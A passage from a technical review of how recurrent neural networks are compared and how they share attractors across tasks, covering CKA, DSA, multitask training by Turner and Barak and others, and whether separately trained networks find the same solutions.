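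*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) offers a corrected version of CKA. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They repeatedly shuffle the rows of one matrix, recompute the score each time, and set the real score to zero unless it exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. This assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but the time points of a recurrent network are not. Neighbouring time points resemble each other, so shuffling whole trials would be safer than shuffling individual time points, which would make the chance level look too low.

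### Comparing dynamics with fitted linear operators

Predictivity, CKA and CCA do not change if one shuffles the time points of both networks in the same way, because they compare which states occur and not the order in which they occur. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that both SVCCA and CKA separate trained networks by architecture, but a difference in these scores need not reflect a difference in dynamics.

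Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, compares the rules that carry each network from one state to the next. It relies on the fact that a nonlinear rule can become linear when one adds coordinates. For example, suppose x halves at every step while y becomes 0.5y + x². The rule for y is not linear in x and y, but it is linear in x, y and x², since x² simply falls to a quarter of its value. DSA uses earlier states as its additional coordinates:

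1. For each network, join the state at each time to the states at several earlier times.
2. Reduce these long vectors to r coordinates, scaled to equal variance.
3. Fit the r × r matrix A that best predicts the coordinates one step later.
4. Find the rotation or reflection C that brings the two matrices closest together, and measure the remaining difference:

d(A_X, A_Y) = min_C ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

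The C on both sides expresses the same rule in rotated coordinates. A distance near zero suggests that the two systems are conjugate, meaning that relabeling the states of one gives the other. An angular version of the measure runs from 0 to π.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on systems with known dynamics. They deformed the activity of a ring attractor to make it less flat, and the angular distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. When they gradually turned a line attractor into a ring, the distance from the original line stayed near zero until the ends had almost joined, then jumped to almost π/2. They also compared three decision-making systems: one with two stable fixed points, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable fixed point. They chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable, but DSA still separated the systems almost perfectly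 by using the noise in individual trials.

These tests do not establish that a small distance always means equivalent dynamics, and *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) gives a counterexample. It compares two systems whose states are endless sequences of symbols, one using two symbols and the other three. Each step shifts the sequence by one place. Only a sequence that repeats a single symbol stays the same when shifted, so the first system has two such sequences and the second has three, and no relabelling can turn one system into the other. But their exact, infinite-dimensional linear operators match after a rotation, so even a perfect fit would give a distance of zero.

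The DSA distance can also be large for equivalent systems. Godara and colleagues took a system that moves steadily towards the midpoint of an interval and relabelled the positions, as if measuring them with an unevenly marked ruler. This left the dynamics the same, but the distance, divided by the square root of r, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the markings became more uneven. Their alternative considers only matches that come from an actual relabelling of states, and its distance never exceeded about 0.08. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one, which a researcher comparing two trained networks would not usually know.

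DSA also depends on how well the linear fit captures the dynamics. According to *KoopSTD*, methods of this kind can struggle when a system combines several timescales. The distance varies with the number of earlier states, or delays, and with r, so distances from different papers are not comparable. For the flip-flop task, Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays, while Qian and Pehlevan used 8 delays spaced 10 steps apart.

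Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured a baseline for DSA distance by splitting a single network's trajectories into two halves and comparing them. The true distance is zero, but the 95% intervals ranged from 0.006–0.009 on one version of the flip-flop task to 0.057–0.102 on one version of sine wave generation. Distances between separately trained networks were about ten times larger on average.

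### Comparing weights

Huang and colleagues also compare the recurrent weights directly. The numbering of the units is arbitrary, so they look for the reordering P that brings the two matrices closest together:

d(W₁, W₂) = min_P ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

A 128-unit network has too many orderings to try them all, so the software searches for a good one. When Huang and colleagues compared trained matrices with shuffled copies of themselves, the search correctly gave a difference of zero.

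Two networks can have the same dynamics even if the distance between their weights is large. In a tanh network, reversing the sign of a unit's activity and of all its connections to other units, inputs and outputs leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to one of the two mutually exciting units described earlier changes both 0.9 weights to −0.9. No reordering of the units undoes the change, so the weight distance is about 2.5, although the networks have the same fixed points apart from the sign of that unit's activity.

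### A copy padded with noise

Qian and Pehlevan use a simple example to show how far the activity measures can disagree. Suppose the reference network's activity is X = LW, where L contains k underlying variables at P time points and W spreads them over N units. The other network's activity is

Y = [LQ, σZ].

Its first k units contain LQ, the underlying variables L rotated by Q. The other N − k units contain σZ, where Z is independent random noise irrelevant to the task and σ is a large number.

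Predicting Y from X gives a very low score. X predicts the copy perfectly, but the noise accounts for nearly all of Y's variance, and k directions capture only about k/P of the variance of random noise. CKA is also low, at most about √(k/P), because the dot products between Y's hidden vectors mostly reflect the noise. Predicting X from Y gives a score of 1, because a linear map can give the noisy units zero weight, undo the rotation and apply W. CCA also gives 1, since it finds k pairs of perfectly correlated directions regardless of their variance.

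With three underlying variables, as in the three-bit flip-flop, and 1,000 time points, the scores are:

| Measure | (x, 0) compared with (x, x²) | Reference compared with noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity, first to second | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Predictivity, second to first | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.95 | at most about 0.05 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |

The example matters for any attempt to find new solutions by penalising similarity, because a network could lower its CKA with the reference almost to zero by adding noise while still solving the task in the old way. To prevent this, Qian and Pehlevan penalise how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's. CCA would also work, with slightly more computation, but SVCCA might not. If the noise held more than 99% of the variance, a 99% cut-off would remove the copy and keep only noise. Huang and colleagues apply the same cut-off before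 DSA, so their procedure would also discard the copy.

Even perfect predictivity shows only that Y contains the reference network's activity. The readout might use other units instead of the copy. Whether two networks have "the same solution" therefore depends on the measure. The noisy copy has the same solution as the reference network if that means containing the reference network's variables, but not if it means arranging the inputs in the same overall geometry.

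## Recurrent networks trained on several tasks at once

Turner and Barak trained recurrent networks on pairs of simple tasks, and designed the experiment so that the wiring would not determine whether the tasks shared attractors. The networks used the same attractors for both tasks whenever the required outputs allowed it. Studies with richer sets of tasks also report a good deal of sharing, but in those studies it is harder to tell whether a bias in training produced the sharing or the tasks required it.

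### Tasks that differ only in what the network must remember

In all of Turner and Barak's tasks, the network receives brief pulses of varying size at random times. The tasks differ in the output the network must produce between pulses, which determines whether they require fixed points, a limit cycle, a line attractor or a plane attractor.

The pulses have the same statistics and the outputs cover the same range in every task, so neither can explain why two tasks have different representations. Each task also has its own input channel and output channel. If two tasks shared an output, the network would need different hidden states whenever the tasks required different values. The network receives no cue indicating the current task.

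Turner and Barak used three kinds of training:

- In gated training, each trial has pulses for only one task, and the training error ignores the other task's output.
- In orthogonal training, each trial again has pulses for only one task, but the other output must be zero.
- In parallel training, pulses for both tasks arrive at random times in the same trial, and both outputs must be correct.

Suppose two tasks each store one bit, as an output of 1 or 2. Gated training needs only two hidden states, one that outputs (1, 1) and one that outputs (2, 2), because the error ignores the idle task's output. Orthogonal training requires four output pairs: (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Parallel training also requires four, one for each combination of bits. Each hidden state gives only one output pair, so both need at least four states. With six such tasks, the minimum is 2 states for gated training,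 12 for orthogonal and 64 for parallel.

Gated training is therefore the version that tests for a bias, because it allows the tasks to share states but doesn't require it. Any network that solves the orthogonal version also gives the correct output on every gated trial.

Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on pairs of tasks. Under gated training, a linear classifier failed to separate the two tasks' activity in nearly all networks. The activity overlapped completely when both tasks required the same kind of attractor, and still occupied similar regions of the state space when one required fixed points and the other a limit cycle. Under orthogonal training, the attractors were separate because the required outputs force them to be.

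A limit cycle can support even a constant output, as long as the readout weights are zero along the directions in which the state circles. Turner and Barak suggest that neuroscientists could use this, because a circuit whose activity oscillates while its output is constant may be able to output that oscillation in another context.

Under orthogonal and parallel training, networks that learned between two and six fixed-point tasks developed unstable eigenvalues in proportion to the number of tasks, as expected when each task adds an independent output. Gated networks developed only one unstable eigenvalue, however many tasks they learned. The results were similar for GRU networks, whose units have learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep.

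### How the first attractor captures the second task

Turner and Barak trace the sharing to the order in which attractors form. To watch this happen, they trained networks with a recurrent weight matrix of the form W = mnᵀ, where m and n have only two columns each. Leaving out the constant bias terms, the state during silence follows

h(t+1) = tanh(m κ(t)), where κ(t) = nᵀh(t).

The next state depends only on the two numbers in κ, so the whole of the dynamics fits on a flat plot. W also has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. When one of these networks learned two one-bit tasks in parallel, training went as follows:

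1. At first both eigenvalues were smaller than 1 in magnitude. The state with no activity, called the origin, was the only stable one, so the effect of any pulse died away.
2. Training pushed one eigenvalue past 1. The origin became unstable, and a stable fixed point appeared on each side of it.
3. Pulses from either task now led to these two points, because the recurrent weights act on a state in the same way whichever channel produced it.
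4. Two states cannot hold two independent bits, so some error remained. Training pushed the second eigenvalue past 1, and shortly afterwards another pair of stable points appeared. The network then had four, enough for every combination.

Under gated training, the two points from step 2 are enough for both tasks. Too little error remains after step 3 to make the network develop any other structure.

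In a network of two unconnected units with recurrent weights of 1.2 and 0.9, one task can use another task's attractor. If a pulse from task B puts the units in the state (0.1, 0.5), the first unit's activity grows and settles at about 0.66, while the second's decays to zero. The opposite pulse, which produces (−0.1, −0.5), leads to (−0.66, 0). The first unit therefore stores task B's bit, even though the pulse mostly drove the second, and training only has to connect task B's output to the first unit. If the first unit had to store task A's bit at the same time, task B would need the second unit, whose weight would have to rise above 1.

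Turner and Barak argue that a limit cycle forms close to existing fixed points because gradient descent changes each recurrent weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that sends the signal. Training therefore mostly alters the dynamics in directions where the network is already active.

The timing of the drops in error fits Turner and Barak's explanation. In three rank-2 networks, one for each kind of training, the error fell each time an eigenvalue passed 1, which happened twice in the orthogonal and parallel networks and once in the gated one. This is only a correlation in three very small networks, although the eigenvalue counts in larger networks show the same pattern. Turner and Barak also point to other systems that learn in stages, such as deep linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns in their data first. *KPFlow* (2025) develops mathematical tools meant to explain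 how gradient descent produces this bias.

### What the starting point decides

If this explanation is right, a network that already has separate attractors should keep them under gated training, because its error is close to zero and gradient descent has almost nothing to correct. This would explain the result of Turner and Barak's retraining test, in which attractors built by orthogonal training stayed separate under gated training with added noise. The bias would then come from the path that training takes from its starting point.

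The retraining test doesn't show how often training would find the separate solution by itself. A network placed at almost any solution with near-zero error will tend to stay there, even if gradient descent would almost never reach that solution. The test uses only one alternative starting point, chosen because it already solves the problem, so it doesn't show what happens from the many starting points in between.

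Turner and Barak's main networks start with small weights, so they have to build their attractors from nothing. Large random initial weights are the obvious alternative to test, because many eigenvalues are then already unstable and two tasks might each use a different part of the existing dynamics. Turner and Barak got similar eigenvalue counts with another initialization meant to produce rich learning, so the result does not depend on one choice of starting weights. Qian and Pehlevan varied g from 0.01 to 1.5 and found that ordinary networks reached the same solution every time, but each network learned only one task.

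Earlier training can also leave a network with attractors. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) compares networks with different pretraining. One kind of pretraining produced a smooth map of position from roughly four plane attractors. Another produced four separate fixed points that stored a memory of landmarks, but no map. The strength of these components predicted how well the networks performed after later training on navigation tasks. A bias measured only in networks that start without attractors may therefore not carry over to networks, or animals, with earlier training or experience.

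The retraining result may also depend on what the training penalises. Adding noise did not remove the attractors that the task doesn't need, but a penalty on weight size could slowly remove them, because unstable eigenvalues require fairly large weights.

### Where tasks sit on a shared line

When several tasks share a line attractor, they may use the same stretch of it or different ones. Turner and Barak studied this with tasks in which the network receives a pulse of size v and must then hold the value of a function φ(v). They trained rank-2 networks on six functions at once: v, v², v⁴, 1 − v, (1 − v)² and (1 − v)⁴. In the two networks they show, all six tasks used a single line attractor.

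For each pair of tasks, they measured how much the positions that the tasks used on the line overlapped. They then compared two ways of predicting the overlap from the functions alone:

- ordinary distance: ∫ (φ₁(v) − φ₂(v))² dv
- steepness distance: ∫ (|φ₁′(v)| − |φ₂′(v)|)² dv

The two distances can differ sharply. For pulses between 0 and 1, the ordinary distance is 0.03 from v to v² and 0.33 from v to 1 − v. The steepness distance is 0.33 from v to v² but zero from v to 1 − v, because v and 1 − v both have a slope of magnitude 1 everywhere.

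Steepness distance predicted the overlap much better, though not perfectly. The relationship was stronger in networks that learned only one pair of functions at a time and had no rank-2 constraint.

Turner and Barak explain this by the linear readout. Where a function is steep, a small change in the pulse requires a large change in the output, so the corresponding hidden states have to be further apart along the line. The functions v and 1 − v need the same spacing, so a network can use the same hidden states for both and switch from one output to the other by reversing the sign of the readout weight and adding a constant. The readout cannot turn v⁴ into (1 − v)⁴ this way. The network would have to change the nonlinear path from the pulse to the hidden state, so that a pulse of 0.9 leads to the state that a pulse of 0.1 led to before.

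Turner and Barak present this as an intuition, using a simplified one-dimensional picture. The evidence also comes from one small family of functions, but within that family, a network can use the same hidden states for two tasks that require nearly opposite outputs.

### Networks that perform 15 or 20 cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists usually train multitask networks on versions of the tasks they give to animals. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) follows up a study by Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained single networks on 20 such tasks. In both studies, the network receives a stimulus, such as a direction, and a rule input that identifies the current task. All tasks use the same outputs, which indicate when and in which direction to respond.

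After training, Yang and colleagues found clusters of hidden units that were active in particular groups of tasks. One cluster supported the "anti" tasks, in which the correct response is opposite to the stimulus. Switching off a cluster impaired the tasks that shared its computation and left others largely intact. The clusters corresponded more to shared processes than to individual tasks, which is evidence of both reuse and specialization.

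Driscoll and colleagues looked for the dynamics behind these clusters, using networks trained on up to 15 tasks. Because the rule input stays on throughout a trial, two tasks rarely have fixed points in exactly the same places. Driscoll and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one rule input to the other:

input(α) = (1 − α) × rule 1 + α × rule 2

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. They counted a fixed point that the task relied on as shared if it moved smoothly over the whole range of α without changing stability.

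One network was trained on two tasks: remembering a direction and then responding towards it, or remembering a direction and then responding away from it. While the stimulus was on, the network's state went to a different fixed point for each task. After that, the network had computed the direction of the response, and it stored that direction in the same ring attractor for both tasks.

Networks might share attractors only to save space when they are small. Driscoll and colleagues therefore trained networks nearly ten times as large and removed the noise, and these networks still shared them.

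In networks trained on 15 tasks, tasks that needed the same kind of memory shared attractors. Two categorization tasks used the same pair of fixed points, which stored the category rather than the exact stimulus, and several tasks that required a direction shared a ring attractor. Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable pieces dynamical motifs. Some tasks shared much less. For example, the network used separate dynamics when comparing two stimuli to decide whether they matched.

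They also tested whether a network could reuse its motifs to learn a new task, which was to remember a direction and then respond away from it. They froze all of the network's weights and trained only one new rule input. If the network had already learned one task with the same memory and another with the same reversal, it learned the new task about as fast as a network that had practised all 14 other tasks. If it had not learned the reversal, learning was much slower or failed. Since the recurrent weights could not change, the new task had to run on dynamics that the frozen network could already produce.

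Part of this sharing comes from the design of the tasks, which all use the same output channels, so two tasks that require the same response must have some activity in common. Turner and Barak mainly criticize these task sets because similar computations tend to come with similar inputs and outputs. Driscoll and colleagues compared their trained networks with untrained ones and found that the grouping of tasks came from learning. But untrained networks don't produce the required outputs either, so the comparison cannot rule out the shared outputs as a cause.

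Driscoll and colleagues suggest that their networks are modular mainly because the tasks share subtasks, and that gradient descent may also contribute. Most of the networks were trained with penalties on large weights and high activity, which could favour reusing modules across tasks independently of any bias in gradient descent.

With the interpolation method, a smooth path between two fixed points is reasonable evidence that the tasks share them, but a break is weak evidence that they don't, because some other path might be smooth. Driscoll and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that any two motifs are separate.

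*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports the same mixture of sharing and separation in 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. Activity during four of the tasks lay in largely overlapping subspaces. Activity during the fifth, which required memory because the options appeared one after another, lay in a nearly orthogonal subspace.

### Many questions about one stimulus

Reuse can take a different form when all the tasks concern the same stimulus. If the stimuli are berries that vary in colour and shape, a network might represent colour along one hidden direction and shape along another. A readout trained to separate red from blue berries of one shape would then also work on the other shapes. Researchers call such a representation abstract.

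In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) studied how these representations arise in feedforward networks. Their stimuli varied along five underlying variables, which they scrambled into a high-dimensional input with a participation ratio of about 190. They then trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions about each stimulus. Each answer depended on which side of a random flat boundary the stimulus lay in the space of the five variables.

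When Johnston and Fusi trained a network to answer one question, its hidden activity collapsed to a single dimension. When they trained it on more than five, the representation became abstract. They tested for abstraction by training a linear classifier on half of the stimulus space and applying it to the other half. With eight questions, the classifier was more than 90% correct.

They explain this by the dimension of the answers. A linear readout must be able to recover the answers to all P questions from the hidden layer. Since every answer depends on the same D variables, most of the variation in the answers lies in about min(P, D) dimensions. Gradient descent strengthens a hidden component with about that many dimensions. For 15 questions about five variables, that is about five dimensions, which the questions share. The approximation is better when D is large.

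The hidden layer did not keep the more complicated structure of the scrambled input, although a linear readout could already answer the questions quite well from that input. This held even in networks whose hidden layers were all as wide as the input. The result is good evidence that training favours the simpler representation, at least when the tasks have variables in common.

Johnston and Fusi also trained networks on questions that had no such variables in common. They divided the stimulus space into a grid and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. The answers to different questions were then almost uncorrelated, so P questions required about P dimensions, and the networks did not recover the original variables. But when they trained networks on 15 ordinary questions and 45 grid questions together, the representations remained strongly abstract. The networks used one common structure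 for the ordinary questions and added a smaller nonlinear component for the grid questions.

In another version, each training example gave the correct answer to only one question. The networks still formed abstract representations, but needed 11 questions instead of eight to reach the same classification score. This resembles gated training, but in Turner and Barak's network the input channel indicates which task is running. Johnston and Fusi's network gets the same stimulus whichever question counts, so its hidden activity has to support all the answers at once.

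Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, extended this work to recurrent networks that receive a series of noisy measurements of the same stimulus. They proved that any system that optimally estimates the probability of each answer must contain an estimate of the underlying variables. The proof requires at least as many questions as variables, boundaries that together cover every direction, and noise in the measurements.

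The noise is necessary because it makes the probability of a "yes" depend on how far the stimulus is from the boundary. Suppose one question asks whether x₁ is positive and another whether x₂ is positive. If the network gives probabilities of 84% and 98%, its estimate of x₁ must be about one standard error above zero, and its estimate of x₂ about two. The two probabilities together locate the stimulus. Without noise, both answers would be "yes" however far the stimulus was from either boundary.

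Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on stimuli with two underlying variables. A linear decoder fitted to three quadrants of the stimulus space recovered the variables in the fourth almost as well as in the others, with a median R² of 0.96 against 0.97. In a network that answered 24 questions, the fixed points covered a two-dimensional sheet, forming one continuous attractor. A network that stored only the answers might need hundreds of separate states, because 24 straight lines can divide a plane into as many as 301 regions. A network trained without noise did not form the sheet.

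The theorem accounts for only part of this result. It implies that the network must contain the estimate, and that a linear readout can recover it if the network's output function is roughly S-shaped. It does not rule out further dimensions unrelated to the estimate, so it does not explain the empirical finding that, after training, most of the activity lay near a simple sheet (three principal components held about 85% of the variance).

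### When tasks get parts of their own

Turner and Barak conclude that recurrent networks may not form modules without a specific incentive, and that a modular representation is therefore a sign of some constraint. Later experiments mostly support this, if task demands also count as a constraint.

The activation function strongly affects whether individual units specialize. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. Among those that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU units, whose activity cannot be negative and has no upper limit, formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh units formed only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

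Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings in tanh networks, but the groupings weren't aligned with single units. Their explanation is that a network benefits from using perpendicular subspaces for computations that might interfere with each other. If activity can't be negative and large activity is penalized, the easiest way to keep the subspaces perpendicular is to give each computation its own units. A tanh network can use any set of perpendicular directions.

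*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tests this by removing parts of the activity. It compares a task that requires a response opposite to the stimulus with a task that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli, which have no computation in common. For each network, the researchers looked for one part of the activity whose removal impaired only the first task and another whose removal impaired only the second. A score near zero means that they found no such selective effect:

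| How the activity is divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By any set of independent directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Even with the most flexible division, the tanh network's parts are less separate than the softplus network's. The result also doesn't contradict Turner and Barak, because these two tasks require different responses through the same outputs, which favors keeping the tasks separate.

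A penalty that favours sparse networks can also produce modules. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained a feedforward network to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two inputs. The network had no separate branches for these tasks, but under a sparsity penalty it developed groups of weights that served particular calculations.

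How a network is told which task to perform also affects how much its activity for different tasks overlaps. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. In a network that receives an input specifying the movement, activity for different movements lies in nearly the same subspace. In a network with adapters, which modify a shared recurrent core for each task, it lies in highly separate subspaces. Training may explain part of this difference, because the network with task inputs had also practised some simpler movements.

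The order of training can change how much tasks share units. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on all their tasks together, two decision tasks that differed only in which stimulus mattered each had their own group of units, and a third group served both. They also trained networks on one task after another, using a method that protects the weights important to earlier tasks. In these networks, most units served both decision tasks about equally, as did most of the neurons they analysed from monkeys performing similar tasks. A network that learns one task at a time has to fit each new task around the dynamics it already has, which may be closer to how an adult animal learns than the mixed training used in most of these experiments.

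## Whether separately trained recurrent networks find the same solution

If training favours simple dynamics, networks that start from different random weights should often end up with the same dynamics. Researchers have tested this by training hundreds or thousands of networks on one task, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues write that networks with similar performance can have "strikingly different internal solutions", while Qian and Pehlevan write that networks trained on one task often reach "effectively the same solution". Much of the conflict arises because the groups used different tasks and measures and compared different networks.

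### The same fixed points in different geometries

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 random starting points for each combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, producing a sine wave at a frequency set by the input, and context-dependent integration, in which the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a context input that indicates which stream to add up.

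For the flip-flop task, they converted each network's fixed points into a graph. They started the network near each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed point it reached next. The resulting table of transition probabilities does not depend on where the points lie in the hidden space. A typical network had the eight stable points and connecting saddles that Sussillo and Barak had described. The tables were very similar across architectures and activation functions, whereas SVCCA, which compares the geometry of the activity, separated the same networks by both.

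The results were similar for the other two tasks. In the sine wave networks, each frequency had a single fixed point at the centre of a circular trajectory, and activity near that point rotated at about the required frequency. All the integration networks had an approximate line attractor, but ordinary ("vanilla") RNNs integrated the input along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while networks with gated units spread the integration over many directions with eigenvalues near 1. Networks with the same kind of attractor can therefore use very different numbers of dimensions for the same task.

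On the integration task, SVCCA rated trained ReLU networks as more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. The score therefore reflected the activation function more than what the networks had learned.

The agreement between the networks' fixed points may be slightly overstated. The graph comparison requires networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded flip-flop networks that had an unusual number. Fewer than 10% were discarded, but they were the networks most likely to have found a different solution.

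### Tasks with several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They first trained a network of two tanh units and four weights, from 10,000 random starting points, to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in a fixed time. Some of the trained networks had a stable fixed point near the target, some had a limit cycle that passed near it, and in others the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

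A simpler version without the tanh shows why training can reach different solutions from different starting points. Suppose the network must move its state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in exactly two steps. It can rotate the state by 45° per step, for a total of 90°, or by 225° per step, for a total of 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°. The weight from the first unit to the second is 0.71 in one solution and −0.71 in the other. Any continuous path between them passes through a network where this weight is zero, and that network fails because the first unit's activity never reaches the second. The two solutions are therefore disconnected, and the starting weights usually determine which one gradient descent reaches. In the tanh network, Turner and colleagues found both isolated solutions and a continuous surface of solutions.

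They then trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one of these, delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses separated by a variable delay and must report which was larger. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse as a slow point, while others stored it as a limit cycle, with a different cycle for each size.

In interval reproduction, a "ready" pulse and a "set" pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network must respond the same number of steps after "set". One network used the same path through its hidden space for the interval before "set" and the interval after it. The "ready" pulse started a countdown from the longest possible interval, and the "set" pulse moved the network to an earlier point on that path. If the "set" pulse came too late, this network responded before it arrived. Another network used a separate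 region for each interval, with a limit cycle in the region for the first. The two networks gave the same answers on the training intervals and differed only on longer ones.

Turner and colleagues found that separately trained recurrent networks reached a small number of solutions. They reduced each network to a graph whose nodes are regions of hidden space where the network gives the same output and responds the same way to later inputs. For interval reproduction, four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 vanilla networks. The architecture changed how common each solution was, and the most common solution in GRUs never appeared among the vanilla networks.

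When Turner and colleagues tested context-dependent integration, one of the tasks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had used, they found differences of degree but no qualitatively different solutions. This suggests that the choice of task explains much of the disagreement. Turner and colleagues conjecture that networks reach the same solution when the task requires an informative output at every moment, and different solutions when it requires such an output only at the end of a trial. Kurtkaya and colleagues' delayed-response networks fit this conjecture, since they respond only at the end of a trial and use either slow points or limit cycles.

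Recurrent networks trained to generate rhythms can find different solutions even when they must produce output continuously. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch their output between four frequency bands and sustain it throughout each 4.5-second interval. The networks varied in how they switched between a given pair of rhythms. Sometimes different units took over, sometimes the average activity shifted, and sometimes the units changed their timing relative to one another. However, the training error depended only on how much of the output's power fell in the required band, which leaves a network more freedom than a target value at every time step would.

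### The contravariance principle

Huang and colleagues studied what makes independently trained networks more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks across four tasks: flip-flop, delayed discrimination, sine wave generation, and path integration, in which the network tracks its position from its speed and direction. Most conditions had 50 networks of 128 units each. They stopped training each network shortly after it reached a fixed error for its task, so that the networks being compared performed about equally well.

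One of their aims was to test the contravariance principle, which they attribute to Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. According to this principle, solutions to harder tasks differ less, because fewer networks can meet the requirements. For example, the networks that can store four bits are only some of those that can store three.

Adding a requirement to a task can only remove solutions, but the remaining ones are not necessarily more alike. Suppose four solutions to an easy task have the values 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on some property. The average difference between two of them is 0.5. If a harder version of the task rules out the two middle solutions, the difference between the remaining two is 1. Training may also reach only a few of the possible solutions. Whether harder tasks lead to more similar solutions therefore has to be tested on trained networks.

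Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding more input and output channels. In delayed discrimination, they also tried lengthening the delay and requiring the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. They measured differences in dynamics with DSA and differences in recurrent weights after finding the best reordering of the units. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the error varied between networks. They found the following:

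| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| More units | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty on rank or on total absolute weight | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The results for dynamics and behaviour support the principle, and the dynamics result also held for networks trained to predict a chaotic system with 16 to 32 variables. In delayed discrimination, networks that had to report the size of the difference developed additional line attractors. This fits Turner and colleagues' conjecture that a more informative output allows fewer different solutions.

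The weights became less alike as the task became harder, and Huang and colleagues think this is partly because harder tasks require more feature learning. They found that networks also moved further from their starting weights on harder tasks. If two networks each move a distance D in perpendicular directions, those movements alone put them about 1.4D apart, even if both end up with the same dynamics. The distance also scales with the overall size of the weights, so doubling every weight in both networks would double it.

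To test the effect of feature learning directly, Huang and colleagues divided the networks' output by an adjustable factor γ, so that a larger γ gives more feature learning. With a small γ, the weights moved less but the networks' dynamics differed more. A large γ made the dynamics during training more alike, but behaviour on new, longer trials became more variable. The average error on those trials also rose in three of the four tasks, which Huang and colleagues suggest is a sign of overfitting.

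Huang and colleagues measured the effect of network size using a scaling of weights and learning rates that keeps feature learning roughly constant, because wider networks normally learn more lazily, which can make their dynamics less alike. They also divided the distance between two weight matrices by the number of weights, which makes even unrelated random matrices seem closer as the network grows. Going from 64 to 256 units reduces the divided distance eightfold if each weight has variance 1/N, where N is the number of units, and twofold in the scaling they used, where the stored weights have variance N. The result for weights may therefore partly reflect the division, but the division does not affect the results for dynamics or behaviour.

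When Huang and colleagues used SVCCA to compare the hidden activity itself, the four changes did not have the same consistent effects. Their results therefore support the contravariance principle for dynamics, but not for representations in general.

### Training networks to be different

Qian and Pehlevan tried to find solutions that ordinary training misses. For each of three tasks, they trained 40 ordinary 128-unit networks, using ten random seeds at each of four initialization scales. The tasks were context-dependent integration, the three-bit flip-flop, and MemoryPro, in which the network receives an angle, holds it through a delay, and then outputs it. By their measures, the ordinary networks solved each task in essentially the same way. On the flip-flop task, a linear map could perfectly predict the activity of any one of these networks from that of any other.

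They then chose one ordinary network as a reference and trained a new network to solve the task while penalising its similarity to the reference:

total error = task error + 0.05 × r²(Y₀ → X₀)

Here X₀ and Y₀ are the activities of the reference and the new network, restricted to each network's readout null space. The similarity r² measures how well Y₀ linearly predicts X₀. A complete copy of the reference scores 1, which adds 0.05 to the error. Qian and Pehlevan call the first alternative solution alt-1. They then repeated the procedure, penalizing similarity to the earlier solutions, and got a second alternative, alt-2.

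The penalty applies only in the null space because any two networks that solve a task must share the activity that produces the output. On the flip-flop task, for example, three directions must carry the three stored bits, and penalising them would push the network towards wrong answers.

The penalty worked on the flip-flop and MemoryPro tasks. After training, the alternative networks could still predict part of the ordinary networks' activity, but almost none of their null-space activity. DSA also distinguished the alternative networks from the ordinary ones, although the penalty did not use DSA.

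### Memories that move

The ordinary flip-flop networks had eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. The alt-1 network had no fixed points that held any of the eight output states. It had two groups of unstable fixed points, around which activity oscillated, and saddles that seemed to connect the groups. The alt-2 network had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none was stable. Both alternative networks produced slightly but noticeably imperfect outputs.

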